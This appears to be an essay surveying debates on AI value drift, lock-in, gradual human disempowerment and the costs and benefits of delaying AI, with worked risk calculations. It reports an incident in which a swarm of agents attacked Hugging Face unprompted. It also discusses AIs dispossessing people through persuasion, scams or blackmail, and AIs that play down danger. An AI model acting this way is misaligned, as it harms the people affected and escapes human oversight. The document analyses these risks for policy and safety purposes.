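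In a follow-up essay, Carlsmith explains why. Many arguments for worrying about AI assume that if a powerful agent has slightly wrong values and pursues them hard enough, the result will be worthless. Carlsmith notes that people's values also differ slightly. Some of his friends would be content with a future in which everyone has wonderful experiences in a simulation, whereas Yudkowsky thinks such a future would lose nearly everything of value. Someone who took the assumption to its limit would trust nobody with the future, not even themselves, since reading a book tomorrow might slightly change their values. Carlsmith doesn't hold this view or attribute it to Yudkowsky, but he thinks some common ideas about AI risk push people towards it.

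Another reply to Hanson is that people should find out which changes are good before they allow large ones. One commenter hoped for enough progress in philosophy to judge particular changes in detail, and thought this was worth spending more than ten of the next billion years on. Grace had also asked about waiting, but Hanson doubted that it would make any difference in the long run, because people often learn about things only by doing them. If engineers in 1960 had spent 20 years thinking about computers before building any more, he said, they probably wouldn't have come up with much.

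That argument works better for computers than for values, because an engineer can scrap a bad computer, but a society that tries out new values may no longer want to go back. Still, Hanson has a point that somebody would have to enforce the wait, and that its length would depend on progress nobody knows how to make.

### Did people ever have control?

Carlsmith counts a "loss of control" among the things people must avoid. In *A thought on how we describe existential risks from misaligned AI*, the researcher Ben Garfinkel questions a broader use of that phrase, the common claim that AI could make humanity lose control of its future. He doubts that humanity ever had such control. Nobody decided that farming would replace hunting and gathering, or that slavery would become common and hierarchies stricter, and nobody chose the modern world. He thinks no generation really gets to choose what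 comes later as long as competition is strong or culture drifts at random.

He suggests three clearer versions of the worry. The first is that even the most powerful people might have unusually little influence over their own lives. The second is that people might be unusually dissatisfied with their world. The third is that humanity might miss a rare chance to coordinate and take control of its future for the first time. He compares the first to *The Matrix*, where people may have no less say over the distant future than hunter-gatherers had, but far less over their own lives.

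All three could happen even if AI systems behave as their users intend. Garfinkel draws a comparison with the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of nuclear technology, which failed for political reasons that better engineering wouldn't have fixed. He thinks people who assumed that solving alignment would come close to giving humanity control of its future should expect somewhat less from technical work on alignment and perhaps more from work on coordination.

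One reader answered that people can lose the potential for control even if they have never had control. Another made a stronger claim, that AI will take control of the future one way or another, so this is the only chance to decide how. Garfinkel hadn't denied either claim. He agreed that AI could make the future much worse by present standards than farming made it by hunter-gatherers' standards, partly because human biology pushes people towards certain values and AI needn't share that bias. But he treats how bad the outcome will be as a separate question from how much choice people will have.

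Garfinkel also disagrees with the idea that changing values have driven history. He thinks technology and economic life changed, and values mostly followed. He doesn't think, for example, that people took up farming because they had become keener on hierarchy. He guesses that without technological and economic changes, the average society of AD 1000 would have differed less than half as much from that of 10,000 BC. Someone replied that far more people are vegetarian in India than in China, including the parts of China with a similar climate, and that this affects how many animals suffer. Garfinkel agreed that chance differences between cultures can last for centuries and matter a lot. He thinks technology matters more over longer periods, though random drift could become more important if competition weakens.

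If he is right, teaching people to guard their values won't do much by itself, since the next large change in values will probably come from how AI alters work and government.

### Institutions that no longer need people

A government funded by workers' taxes has a reason to keep those workers healthy and educated. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well only because they needed people to take part. If AI can do almost everything better or more cheaply, that need disappears.

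Companies that replace people with AI will outcompete companies that don't, so most people will lose their wages and the bargaining power that comes with them. A state that collects most of its taxes from AI companies will have little incentive to represent its citizens. AI will also produce more and more of what people watch and read, and will keep them company. A culture that left its members too ill or miserable to work used to be at a disadvantage, but once nobody needs their work, such a culture could spread anyway.

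People might try to use one of these systems to repair another, for instance by voting for laws that protect jobs. But companies that profit from AI can spend their growing wealth on lobbying and changing public opinion, which helps them replace still more people. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be permanent and could plausibly end in human extinction, because people need a lot of resources to live well and nobody with power would have much reason to provide them.

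Aligning each AI with its owner doesn't prevent this. Suppose the owner of the haulage firm and all her competitors have AIs that help them replace their drivers. None of the owners wants a country where nobody needs drivers or has to listen to what drivers say. But each owner would lose customers by holding back, and the AIs are doing exactly what their owners ask.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* agrees that culture becomes more dangerous once people's work no longer matters, but argues that most of the argument for gradual disempowerment fails if alignment succeeds. People would lose their wages but still own shares, land and companies. If AIs earn no wages, nearly all income goes to the owners of capital, who will be human. If AIs do earn wages, people can tax them. People with money will also decide what culture sells. Those whom AI exploits will visibly do badly, so others will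 copy the people who are thriving.

For governments, the critic asks how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would lose power, since honest, superintelligent advisers would warn them and such a small group should be able to agree on a response. The critic guesses that everyone losing power despite successful alignment is about a tenth as likely as a catastrophe from misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power among a few people.

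These objections are strong against the claim that *everyone* will lose power, but the drivers could still lose theirs. The critic accepts that a small group might end up with nearly all the wealth and influence, even if nobody in it planned to take over. The point about ownership also depends on what people do with their money. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people own 99 per cent of all capital and AIs own 1 per cent. If people spend so much of their income that their wealth grows by only 5 per cent a year, while the AIs' wealth grows by 10 per cent, the AIs will own half of all capital after about 99 years. A law forbidding AIs to own anything would prevent this, but only for as long as people kept it.

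The critic also makes two general objections. First, handing decisions to AI isn't necessarily bad, since a well-aligned AI could be wiser and less selfish than the people it replaces. Second, because the process is gradual, people can respond when they see it happening, and they will have much better AI to help them than they have now.

The critic also gives the best answer to this second objection, in an attempt to make the argument as convincing as possible. In the critic's scenario, there are about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs, and their AIs don't seek power but aren't fully aligned either. People who let their AIs pursue the AIs' own projects get ahead. To feel comfortable with this, they come to believe that the projects are worthwhile, that AIs deserve a share of the economy, and that it is silly to worry about what happens in 20 years. They prefer AIs that play down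 the danger, and they take warnings as attacks on their status. A sensible minority objects, but it shrinks as its members fall behind or change their minds to fit in.

In this story, people have plenty of time to respond but don't want to. The critic finds the story possible but isn't convinced. It relies on imperfect alignment, which the critic thinks may not last long with millions of AIs working on the problem. But people could adjust their beliefs to suit their interests even if the AI had no faults, and this fits Storr's account of how people come to hold moral views.

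### How values could stop changing

Everything so far assumes that values will keep changing. But in *AGI and lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that advanced AI would let people perfectly preserve a detailed statement of almost any values, and build institutions that would very probably pursue those values competently for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

Values have always changed eventually because people forget, reinterpret and die. A digital mind need not do any of these things. Its owner can store an exact copy and run it later, and the copy will respond as the original did when it was copied.

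Stored data can decay too, but the owner can correct the errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a file contains a billion bits and each bit has a one in a million chance of flipping in any year. A single copy would pick up about 1,000 errors a year. If the owner instead keeps seven copies in different places and once a year resets every bit to whatever most of the copies show, an error can last only if the same bit flips in at least four copies in the same year. The chance of this for any one bit is about 35 × (10⁻⁶)⁴, or 3.5 × 10⁻²³, so the whole file would suffer a lasting error about once in 30 trillion years.

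Even a perfectly preserved constitution needs judges to interpret it in new situations. The philosopher MacAskill describes a possible solution in Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*. A government could have AIs enforce its constitution and keep a copy of an AI that understood what the constitution originally meant. If anyone suspected that the enforcing AIs had changed as they learned, the government could reload the original and have it check them. He compares this to raising the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and letting them decide what the American constitution means.

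He adds that death has always limited the powerful, because even the most entrenched values weaken as new generations replace old ones. Digital beings wouldn't have to die, so if a dictator became one, or handed power to one, power wouldn't later pass to heirs who might not share his values.

In his longer essay, *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), MacAskill thinks several things could give attempts to improve the far future lasting effects, even if they don't prevent extinction. He is replying to people who think such attempts will "wash out". One of these things is space settlement. If a star system turns out to be much easier to defend than to attack, whoever gets it first could keep it indefinitely, and even if the owners later trade, the outcome will depend heavily on who started with what. In *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, he puts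 the chance that AI starts to improve itself explosively within ten years at more than one in three. If it does, many of the developments that could make effects last might arrive in quick succession.

### What could defeat lock-in

Copies protect against errors only if they fail independently. All seven copies might run on software with the same flaw, or the same enemy might alter them all. Copying also cannot repair a mistake that was there from the start, so if the original AI misunderstood its makers, the government will preserve that misunderstanding.

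The institution also has to survive its rivals and never contain enough people willing and able to change it. Finnveden and colleagues claim only that such institutions would be technologically feasible. Whether anyone will build one is a political question, and a government strong enough to do so would first have to defeat or win over everyone who wants something else.

Distance might also be an obstacle to lock-in. One reader of MacAskill's post thought a single culture could dominate one star system but not many, because messages between stars take years and the settlements would grow apart. This would be convincing if the settlers were human, but if every ship carries the same AI and the same means of correcting errors, the settlements can stay alike without communicating. They might still act differently, because acting on the same values can require different things in different places.

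Some people who find lock-in plausible have admitted that little work supports it. Holden Karnofsky argued that this could be the most important century in history, partly because it might produce societies that stay stable for billions of years. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he called his discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and said that no in-depth technical report backed it up. He had some informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel, who later wrote *AGI and lock-in* with Finnveden and Shulman. That paper makes a more careful case, but no one has ever run an institution of the kind it describes.

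It is also unclear whether lasting effects would be good or bad. *Thoughts on William MacAskill’s Better Futures* objects that narrowing the range of possible futures may hardly change how good the future is on average. If people became immortal, for example, they might cling to old values, but they might also learn from their mistakes and become far wiser than anyone who lives only 80 years. So whether a technology that makes values last is dangerous depends on whose values they are and whether the people who hold them can still change their minds.

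### Remedies that pull in opposite directions

Most ways of preventing drift make lock-in easier, while values can still drift under most safeguards against lock-in. The table compares some of these methods.

| Measure | Effect on drift | Effect on lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| A world government that has to approve major changes | Slows it | Makes it easier, because whoever runs the government may be able to stay in power |
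| A constitution that AIs enforce | Stops it wherever the constitution applies | Is itself a form of lock-in |
| Many independent societies | Lets it continue, and competition may drive it | Makes it harder, unless one society conquers the rest |
| A long pause before irreversible steps | Slows it for a time | Makes it less likely if the pause ends, but a pause can become permanent |
| A constitution that expires unless each generation renews it | Slows it a little | Makes it harder, but people whose values have already changed will vote on the renewal |

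Successful alignment adds to the risk of lock-in, because aligned AIs would enforce a dictator's constitution as reliably as anyone else's. This doesn't count against alignment research, but it means people need to decide who may use aligned AI, and for what, before someone uses it to impose their values permanently.

A compromise that makes a few procedures permanent and leaves values open would still lock in some values, because procedures express values too. For example, a constitution could protect free speech, forbid anyone to rule for life and let people revise everything else. This is close to what Carlsmith wants when he asks for room to make moral progress, but some future people may have good reasons to object to the permanent procedures. Keeping them permanent also requires someone who can always stop people from abolishing them, and anyone who can do that already has the kind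 of power the procedures should prevent.

When people can't avoid both drift and lock-in, lock-in usually seems the worse risk. People whose values have drifted can still have doubts, hear an argument or raise children who disagree with them, but under a perfectly enforced constitution none of that would change anything. Drift still matters because lock-in would preserve the values of whoever is in charge when it becomes possible. If AI has just given those people enormous power, flattered them for years or talked them out of what they used to care about, their children may never get the chance to correct it. Hanson's picture of endless change is reassuring only if nobody ever manages to stop the change. Barnett uses similar ideas about drift to argue against delaying AI, on the grounds that waiting wouldn't give people lasting control over values.

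## AI as a vehicle for growth and cultural change

In April 2024, Barnett and Dai argued about delay while commenting on a forum post, *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* (Leong, 2024). The post shared a paper by the philosopher Leonard Dung, who argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Barnett disagreed with much of the paper, and the discussion covered war and human nature before it reached alignment.

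Barnett started from the standard economic models of war, in which rational parties who can negotiate usually prefer a deal to a fight, because fighting destroys things both sides want. The parties in these models don't have to care about each other, so he saw no reason the models shouldn't apply to people and AIs.

Dai thought economists were still confused about why wars happen. In his example, an AI faction is 99 per cent sure it would win a war, and people think their chance is 50 per cent. If each side demands the share it expects to win, the demands add up to 149 per cent of the prize. Both sides would accept less if they expected war to destroy part of the prize, but a deal becomes possible only if they expect it to destroy at least about a third.

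Dai also thought empathy explained some of today's peace. Barnett replied that people presumably had empathy in 1500 too, when war was more common. He suggested wealth, trade and an older population as other possible causes, though he wasn't confident in any of them. He added that if people had become peaceful because their nature changed, human nature must be quite easy to change, and perhaps more like an AI's than Dai thought. Dai said that possibility scared him too. He wanted people to solve both alignment and human safety, and wondered whether Barnett was settling for a future in which they solve neither.

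Barnett answered that he mainly sees AI as a way to speed up technology and economic growth, and their effects, such as cultural change. He doubted that people could ever fully solve alignment in the ambitious sense he thought Dai had in mind. He accepted that someone who expects cultural change to be bad on the whole has a reason to slow AI down. He thinks such change can be bad, but sees little point in delaying it if it is inevitable. He said he cares about influencing human values, but considers that a separate question.

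His case against delay has four premises:

1. No civilisation has had much central control over its values.
2. Aligned AI would not change that.
3. Delaying AI would therefore give people only slightly more control.
4. Delay costs lives that AI might extend.

Barnett has a commercial interest in the conclusion. He co-founded Mechanize, a company that helps AI developers automate work and would probably gain if automation came sooner. Mechanize argues in its essays that full automation is more or less inevitable, and that the main choice people have is whether to hasten it. He may still be right, since his commercial interest doesn't make his arguments less sound.

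### Central control and personal judgement

History mostly supports Barnett's claim about past civilisations, and Garfinkel reached a similar view when he asked whether humanity had ever controlled its future. But human safety doesn't require anyone to control a whole culture. An assistant that warns Bob about Alice's motives protects his judgement without changing anyone else's values. Many countries already give people a few days to cancel a purchase from a doorstep seller, which protects them from persuasion without telling them what to want.

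Barnett also thinks people exaggerate how much moral reasoning has shaped history, compared with ordinary economic forces. He expects aligned AI mainly to make people much richer, and expects them to spend the money on themselves, their families and their friends. As evidence, he cites 2019 figures in which a typical American household devoted about 3 per cent of its spending to gifts and charity.

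Dai worried less about selfishness than about moral and philosophical mistakes. He thought selfish wants would be fairly easy to satisfy once everyone was very rich, so most resources would eventually go to projects that people pursue for moral reasons. Barnett replied that people are already much richer than their ancestors but not obviously more generous. Neither can know how people would behave if they were thousands of times richer. If Dai is right, growth makes bad moral views more dangerous, because people will have more resources to act on them.

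### Why only "slightly" more control?

Barnett had written that future people might have "slightly more control" over the arrival of AI if the present generation waited. Dai asked why only slightly. He took Barnett to mean that alignment is so difficult that even a long delay would barely help, and said he had never seen anyone argue for that. Barnett replied that he instead meant that even if people align AI, cultural and evolutionary forces can still push their values a long way. He wasn't sure he wanted to set out his full reasons.

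He never gave an estimate to support the word "slightly", although much of the argument depends on it. Controlling AI systems is different from controlling culture. Ten more years of research might make AI far less likely to deceive people, even if it did nothing to stop their grandchildren from finding birdsong dull.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, then said the main counterargument is that groups in power can now become immortal and that digital minds will be possible. He referred Barnett to *AGI and lock-in*. Barnett doubted that any group would stay roughly unchanged and keep the same power for a very long time. He split the issue into three questions, using a delay of about a century for more alignment research as his test case.

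| Question | Barnett's answer |
|---|---|
| Is lock-in likely, especially soon after AI makes human labour obsolete? | Some forms are likely. A strong form is plausible but unlikely. |
| Would a century more of alignment research make it more likely? | Probably, but only by a little. |
| Would it be good to make lock-in more likely in this way? | He is very unsure but leans against it, partly because such a policy could restrict innovation and let institutions decay. |

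These answers show that he sees extra control mainly as a way to fix values in place, which he doesn't want. But Dai wants people to be thinking clearly when they make irreversible decisions, and a delay could help with that. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that some group locks in its values soon after AI takes over most work. Even if a delay leaves that chance unchanged, it could still be valuable if the group has better judgement by then.

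If Barnett is right that strong lock-in is unlikely, the stakes are lower. But his second premise also depends on this claim, because a group that could lock in its values would have the control he thinks aligned AI won't provide.

### What a year of delay costs

About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or roughly 0.75 per cent. If AI would end those deaths, building it a year later would mean that about 0.75 per cent of the people now alive die who would otherwise have lived. For the current population, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the chance that AI kills everyone by more than about 0.75 percentage points.

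Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, would clearly accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by 10 percentage points. He would reject a ten-year delay that cut it by only one point, because by his estimate nearly a billion people would die in the meantime. At 60 million deaths a year, the figure would be closer to 600 million, but his conclusion would still hold because a ten-year delay would need to cut the risk by about 7.5 points to be worthwhile.

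Most real disagreements lie between those examples. One of Barnett's critics thinks a well-timed five-year pause could halve the risk. If the risk is 10 per cent, the pause removes one percentage point per year of delay and is worthwhile. If the risk is 5 per cent, it removes only half a point per year and causes more deaths than it prevents.

The calculation leaves out several things that people disagree about. Let *b* be the chance that AI would end deaths that nothing else would have ended. Let *F* be the weight someone gives to future people, as a multiple of the weight they give to everyone now alive. A year's delay might cut the chance of everyone's death by *d* percentage points. It might also cut, by *c* points, the chance that people survive but their values become corrupted for good. Finally, let *h* be how bad that second outcome is compared with everyone's death, on a scale from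 0 to 1. The delay is worthwhile if

(*d* + *h* × *c*) × (1 + *F*) > 0.75 × *b*.

The table uses invented numbers to show how far the answer can move.

| Assumptions | How far a year's delay must cut the chance of everyone's death, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI would certainly end the deaths, and only people now alive count | 0.75 |
| There is a one in five chance that AI would end the deaths | 0.15 |
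| AI would certainly end them, but future people count nine times as much as everyone now alive | 0.075 |
| Only people now alive count, but the delay also cuts the chance of lasting corruption by 1 point, and such a future is half as bad as everyone's death | 0.25 |
| As in the previous row, but the delay raises the chance of lasting corruption by half a point | 1.0 |

New treatments need trials, factories and hospitals, so the deaths wouldn't stop on the day AI arrived. But if AI comes a year later, the treatments will probably come about a year later too. Doubts about the benefit therefore matter only if they are about whether AI would save the lives at all.

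A commenter suggested that society could speed up AI for biology, such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, while slowing down the more dangerous general systems. Barnett doubts that this would save many people. He says more spending on medical research in 1925 wouldn't have given hospitals MRI scanners, because these also depended on other industries, such as large-scale production of liquid helium. He thinks only general AI agents could speed up so much of the economy at once, and that their usefulness also makes them risky. If he is wrong, *b* is lower, because narrower systems could save some of the people who would otherwise die during a delay.

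Future people can outweigh every other consideration. Nick Bostrom's essay *Astronomical Waste* estimated that a civilisation spread across space could support far more than 10²³ lives. If each of those counts as much as a life today, a year's delay is worthwhile even if it cuts the risk of extinction by less than one in a quadrillion. Barnett replies that AIs capable of killing everyone, unlike an asteroid, would probably build a civilisation of their own. Human extinction would then be a disaster for 8 billion people, but it wouldn't leave the universe empty. One commenter answered that he would still care what happened after his death, such as whether those 10²³ lives involved torture.

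Barnett also says that people who favour delay for the sake of the far future have to show that the effects of delay would be both permanent and predictable. Lock-in could make them permanent, but hardly anyone can claim to predict them, which is a good reason to be suspicious of any argument that relies on very large values of *F*.

Human safety enters the calculation through *c* and *h*, and nobody has good estimates of either. Even the sign of *c* is uncertain. A government strong enough to stop AI development everywhere might use that power to impose its own values. If it did, the delay would make lasting corruption more likely.

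### Learning by using it

Barnett also doubts that waiting makes AI much safer. He points out that aircraft, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because many people used them and engineers or doctors fixed the problems that came to light. He thinks stopping development would mostly interrupt that process. A commenter, titotal, agrees that people adapt to technology as it spreads, but asks why this is a reason to go faster, since adapting is harder when change is very quick.

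The objection seems right, and particularly strong for human safety. A plane crash is obvious to the people who built the plane. But someone whose values have slowly changed may say they are very happy with their assistant, so a company that relies on complaints won't learn that anything is wrong. Experience can still help, but only if somebody looks for the damage in other ways, such as comparing users with similar people who don't have the assistant.

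Barnett knows of no historical case in which extra caution before an enormous change clearly turned out to be right. He sees no reason to think humanity would have done better in the long run if Britain had industrialised much more slowly under strict controls. He starts from a presumption of liberty, because caution on the scale of a whole society usually means coercion. That is a fair objection to enforcing a delay. But industrialisation is a weaker guide if AI could let someone make a society's values permanent, because early factories gave no one a way to do that.

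### Bostrom's heart patient

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) has since examined the question from the perspective of people alive today. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether and when to have a dangerous operation. Waiting might bring a better surgeon, but the patient could die first.

His simplest model gives the average person 40 more years without superintelligence. He assumes that with it, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give people about 1,400 more years on average. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence immediately kills everyone, launching it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or when the risk is below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent. Launching at a risk below these limits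 would raise average life expectancy, but that doesn't by itself make the risk acceptable.

That model compares launching now with never launching. In his later models people can wait while safety improves, and the best delay is usually less than ten years unless the risk starts very high and falls slowly. The best delay is longest when safety improves at a moderate rate, because very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow progress makes waiting nearly useless. He expects researchers to learn fastest once they have a finished system to study, so under many of his assumptions it is best to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before releasing it widely. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

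Bostrom's models probably overstate the harm of short delays. If people have an average of 40 years left and the death rate is constant, 2.5 per cent of them die each year, or about 200 million. But his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to only about 62 million a year. The figures differ because much of the world's population is young, and most young people will not die for decades.

Suppose the risk starts at 20 per cent and each year of safety work removes a tenth of whatever remains. Waiting one year then lowers the risk by 2 percentage points. If 2.5 per cent of people die that year, and superintelligence would have had an 80 per cent chance of saving them, the expected loss from waiting is also about 2 points, so the wait barely breaks even. If 0.75 per cent die, the expected loss is only 0.6 points, and waiting remains worthwhile for about ten years, until the risk is down to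 about 7 per cent.

Human judgement hardly affects the simple model either. Bostrom allows life after superintelligence to be better or worse than life now. If people's poor judgement halved the quality of all 1,400 years, the highest risk worth taking would fall only from 97 to 94 per cent, because there are so many extra years. It also matters who rates the quality, because people with corrupted values might call their lives wonderful, just as the viewer in the earlier example gave the influencing feed a 9.

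The best launch date also differs between people, because someone who is old, ill or poor has more reason to want an early launch than someone young and comfortable. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said that he wouldn't call the paper's focus on existing people correct or endorse it all things considered. The mathematician Olle Häggström still objected in *Full speed ahead*, where he reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

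### Losing power peacefully

Barnett mainly objected that "disempowerment" in Dung's paper could describe two very different futures. In one, people receive less than 1 per cent of the world's income but have a high standard of living, and AIs generally treat them well. In the other, AIs keep people poor and oppressed. He thinks something like the first future is the default and considers it "OK". If AI made the world economy 1,000 times as large, 1 per cent of its income would be ten times today's total world income.

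Barnett has compared people in such a future to the aristocracy during the Industrial Revolution, which lost influence as a class, though individual aristocrats didn't necessarily live worse. People could live off their property, as retired people do now. He responds to the worry that AIs would take everything by arguing that any single person is already helpless against the rest of humanity combined, yet the law protects them. AIs may also have interests that matter morally, in which case their prosperity could be good in itself.

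Dai wasn't reassured. In the discussion under Leong's post, he noted that people would consume a lot and produce very little, and that societies have often killed or dispossessed groups like that, such as landlords after communist takeovers. People also couldn't know whether the AIs would keep their promises after becoming more powerful. He thought the AIs might take everything at once, or gradually through scams, persuasion, blackmail and theft.

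Persuasion is the biggest problem of these for Barnett's argument, because much of it can be legal. Property law stops Alice from taking Bob's wood, but it doesn't stop her from persuading him to sell it through a year of friendly messages. If people own 1 per cent of the world and AIs are much more persuasive than they are, people could lose even that share through contracts they willingly sign. Barnett's peaceful future therefore depends on people, or advisers they can trust, recognising bad offers, which requires some of the human safety work that he considers a separate question.

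### Alignment as upkeep

Barnett doubts that anyone will ever finish solving alignment, and *Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake* takes a similar view. It compares alignment to bringing up children, staying married and keeping the peace between countries. Nobody solves these problems once and for all, because the people involved keep changing, as AIs and their users will too. For example, a married person may share only some of the values that their spouse will have in 20 years, so couples have to keep renegotiating.

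A commenter replied that an automated system that was good at managing and negotiating would count as a solution, even if its work never ended. This seems correct. A thermostat solves the problem of keeping a room warm, although it has to turn the heating on and off repeatedly. But somebody still has to choose the temperature, and a thermostat can't detect whether a fever is affecting that person's choice.

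On this view, it makes no sense to delay AI until alignment is finished, but people could reasonably wait until they can find and fix faults faster than new ones appear. These must include faults in their own judgement, because people do the upkeep and may not notice problems if their judgement is impaired.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

By 2026, politicians and the heads of AI companies were also arguing about delaying AI development. In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on a plan for a "verified slowdown" agreed between the United States and China. It would spread the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

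Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, asked for much less in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September. He wants companies to keep training models but to improve them more slowly, so that safety work can keep up. He thinks "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. He proposes three steps: outside evaluators who work inside each company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

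In 2023, Amodei thought a pause made little sense because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous AI. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to.

In January, before that attack, Barnett wrote that current models seemed genuinely ethical in the vast majority of conversations, and that he saw no evidence that they were only pretending. The attack did little economic damage and doesn't show that models pretend, but it does show that good behaviour in ordinary conversations is weak evidence of how large groups of agents will behave. Amodei partly supports Barnett's view that people learn about a technology by using it, since he calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", but he argues that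 developers need time to use that insight before they build the next model.

By the simple calculation, a two-year delay would need to cut the chance of everyone's death by about 1.5 percentage points to be worthwhile. If that chance is 10 per cent, the delay would have to remove roughly a seventh of it. Amodei gives no figure, and "something goes seriously wrong" includes much more than extinction. He recognises the harm of waiting, as his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. He also has an interest in a coordinated slowdown, since he argues that it would let leading companies do safety work without losing their commercial advantage.

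The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported him, but governments didn't. According to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", and China called the proposal a "Cold War playbook".

Amodei published a second essay on 30 November, with more specific commitments. Anthropic would delay the main training of its next leading model by at least six weeks, as La Nación reported in *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. It would also wait 14 days after training each such model before using it in research to improve later ones. Amodei also proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days to stop models from developing their own successors without human involvement.

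Critics thought this was far too little. Häggström had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he changed the 50 to 85 after reading about the 14 days. Even if there were six more generations of models between the start of rapid self-improvement and superintelligence, the waits would add up to only 84 days.

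Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown. He wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a deal with China. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if companies do their jobs carefully.

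### What extra time would have to achieve

According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei hopes companies will use the time gained from a slowdown to improve their operations, align their models, study what happens inside them and test them more thoroughly. These aims all concern AI systems and the companies that build them. He also wants the public to have more time to discuss how society should use AI, which comes closer to human safety. But a slowdown could achieve all of this and still leave Bob as easy to persuade as before.

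One answer is to leave human safety problems to aligned AI, an option that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also considers for many other problems. It notes, too, that success on one problem can help with others. For example, if people use AI to improve how society reasons, decision-makers are less likely to mishandle other problems because they are ignorant or have been manipulated. This suggests spending scarce time first on whatever people need to use AI's help well.

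Some of that work would take a year or two. Researchers could randomly assign volunteers to different AI assistants, or to none, and ask them in interviews a year later what they care about and whether they approve of how they have changed. The persuasion experiments so far have involved short conversations with strangers, so even one year of data on everyday use would be a large improvement.

Researchers could also test defences within months. In the contest between AI and expert debaters, nobody had an assistant to help them resist persuasion. A new experiment could give half the participants an assistant with the defences suggested for Bob's. Researchers could also try to persuade participants of things that are true and useful to them, to see whether the assistant blocks good arguments along with bad ones.

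Companies and governments would need to use the time to decide who may give orders to the most powerful systems and which decisions need a waiting period or a second opinion. Legislation might take longer than two years, but a company could adopt rules for its own executives almost immediately. Such rules should be in place before the systems they govern, because someone who already commands a superintelligent AI has little reason to accept limits on its use.

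If human safety were the only reason to delay AI for two years, this work would have to achieve a lot to justify the delay. Suppose that only people now alive count, that AI would certainly end ordinary deaths, and that a future of lasting corruption is half as bad as everyone dying. The delay would then need to cut the chance of such a future by about 3 percentage points. The required reduction could be much smaller if the delay also made AI itself safer, or if future people count too.

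A slowdown of a year or two is too short to answer some of the most important questions, such as how children who grow up with AI companions turn out as adults, or what people should value. A decade would reveal more about the children, though even those born at its start would be only ten by the end. In the meantime, governments could restrict the products whose effects take longest to appear, while letting medical research continue.
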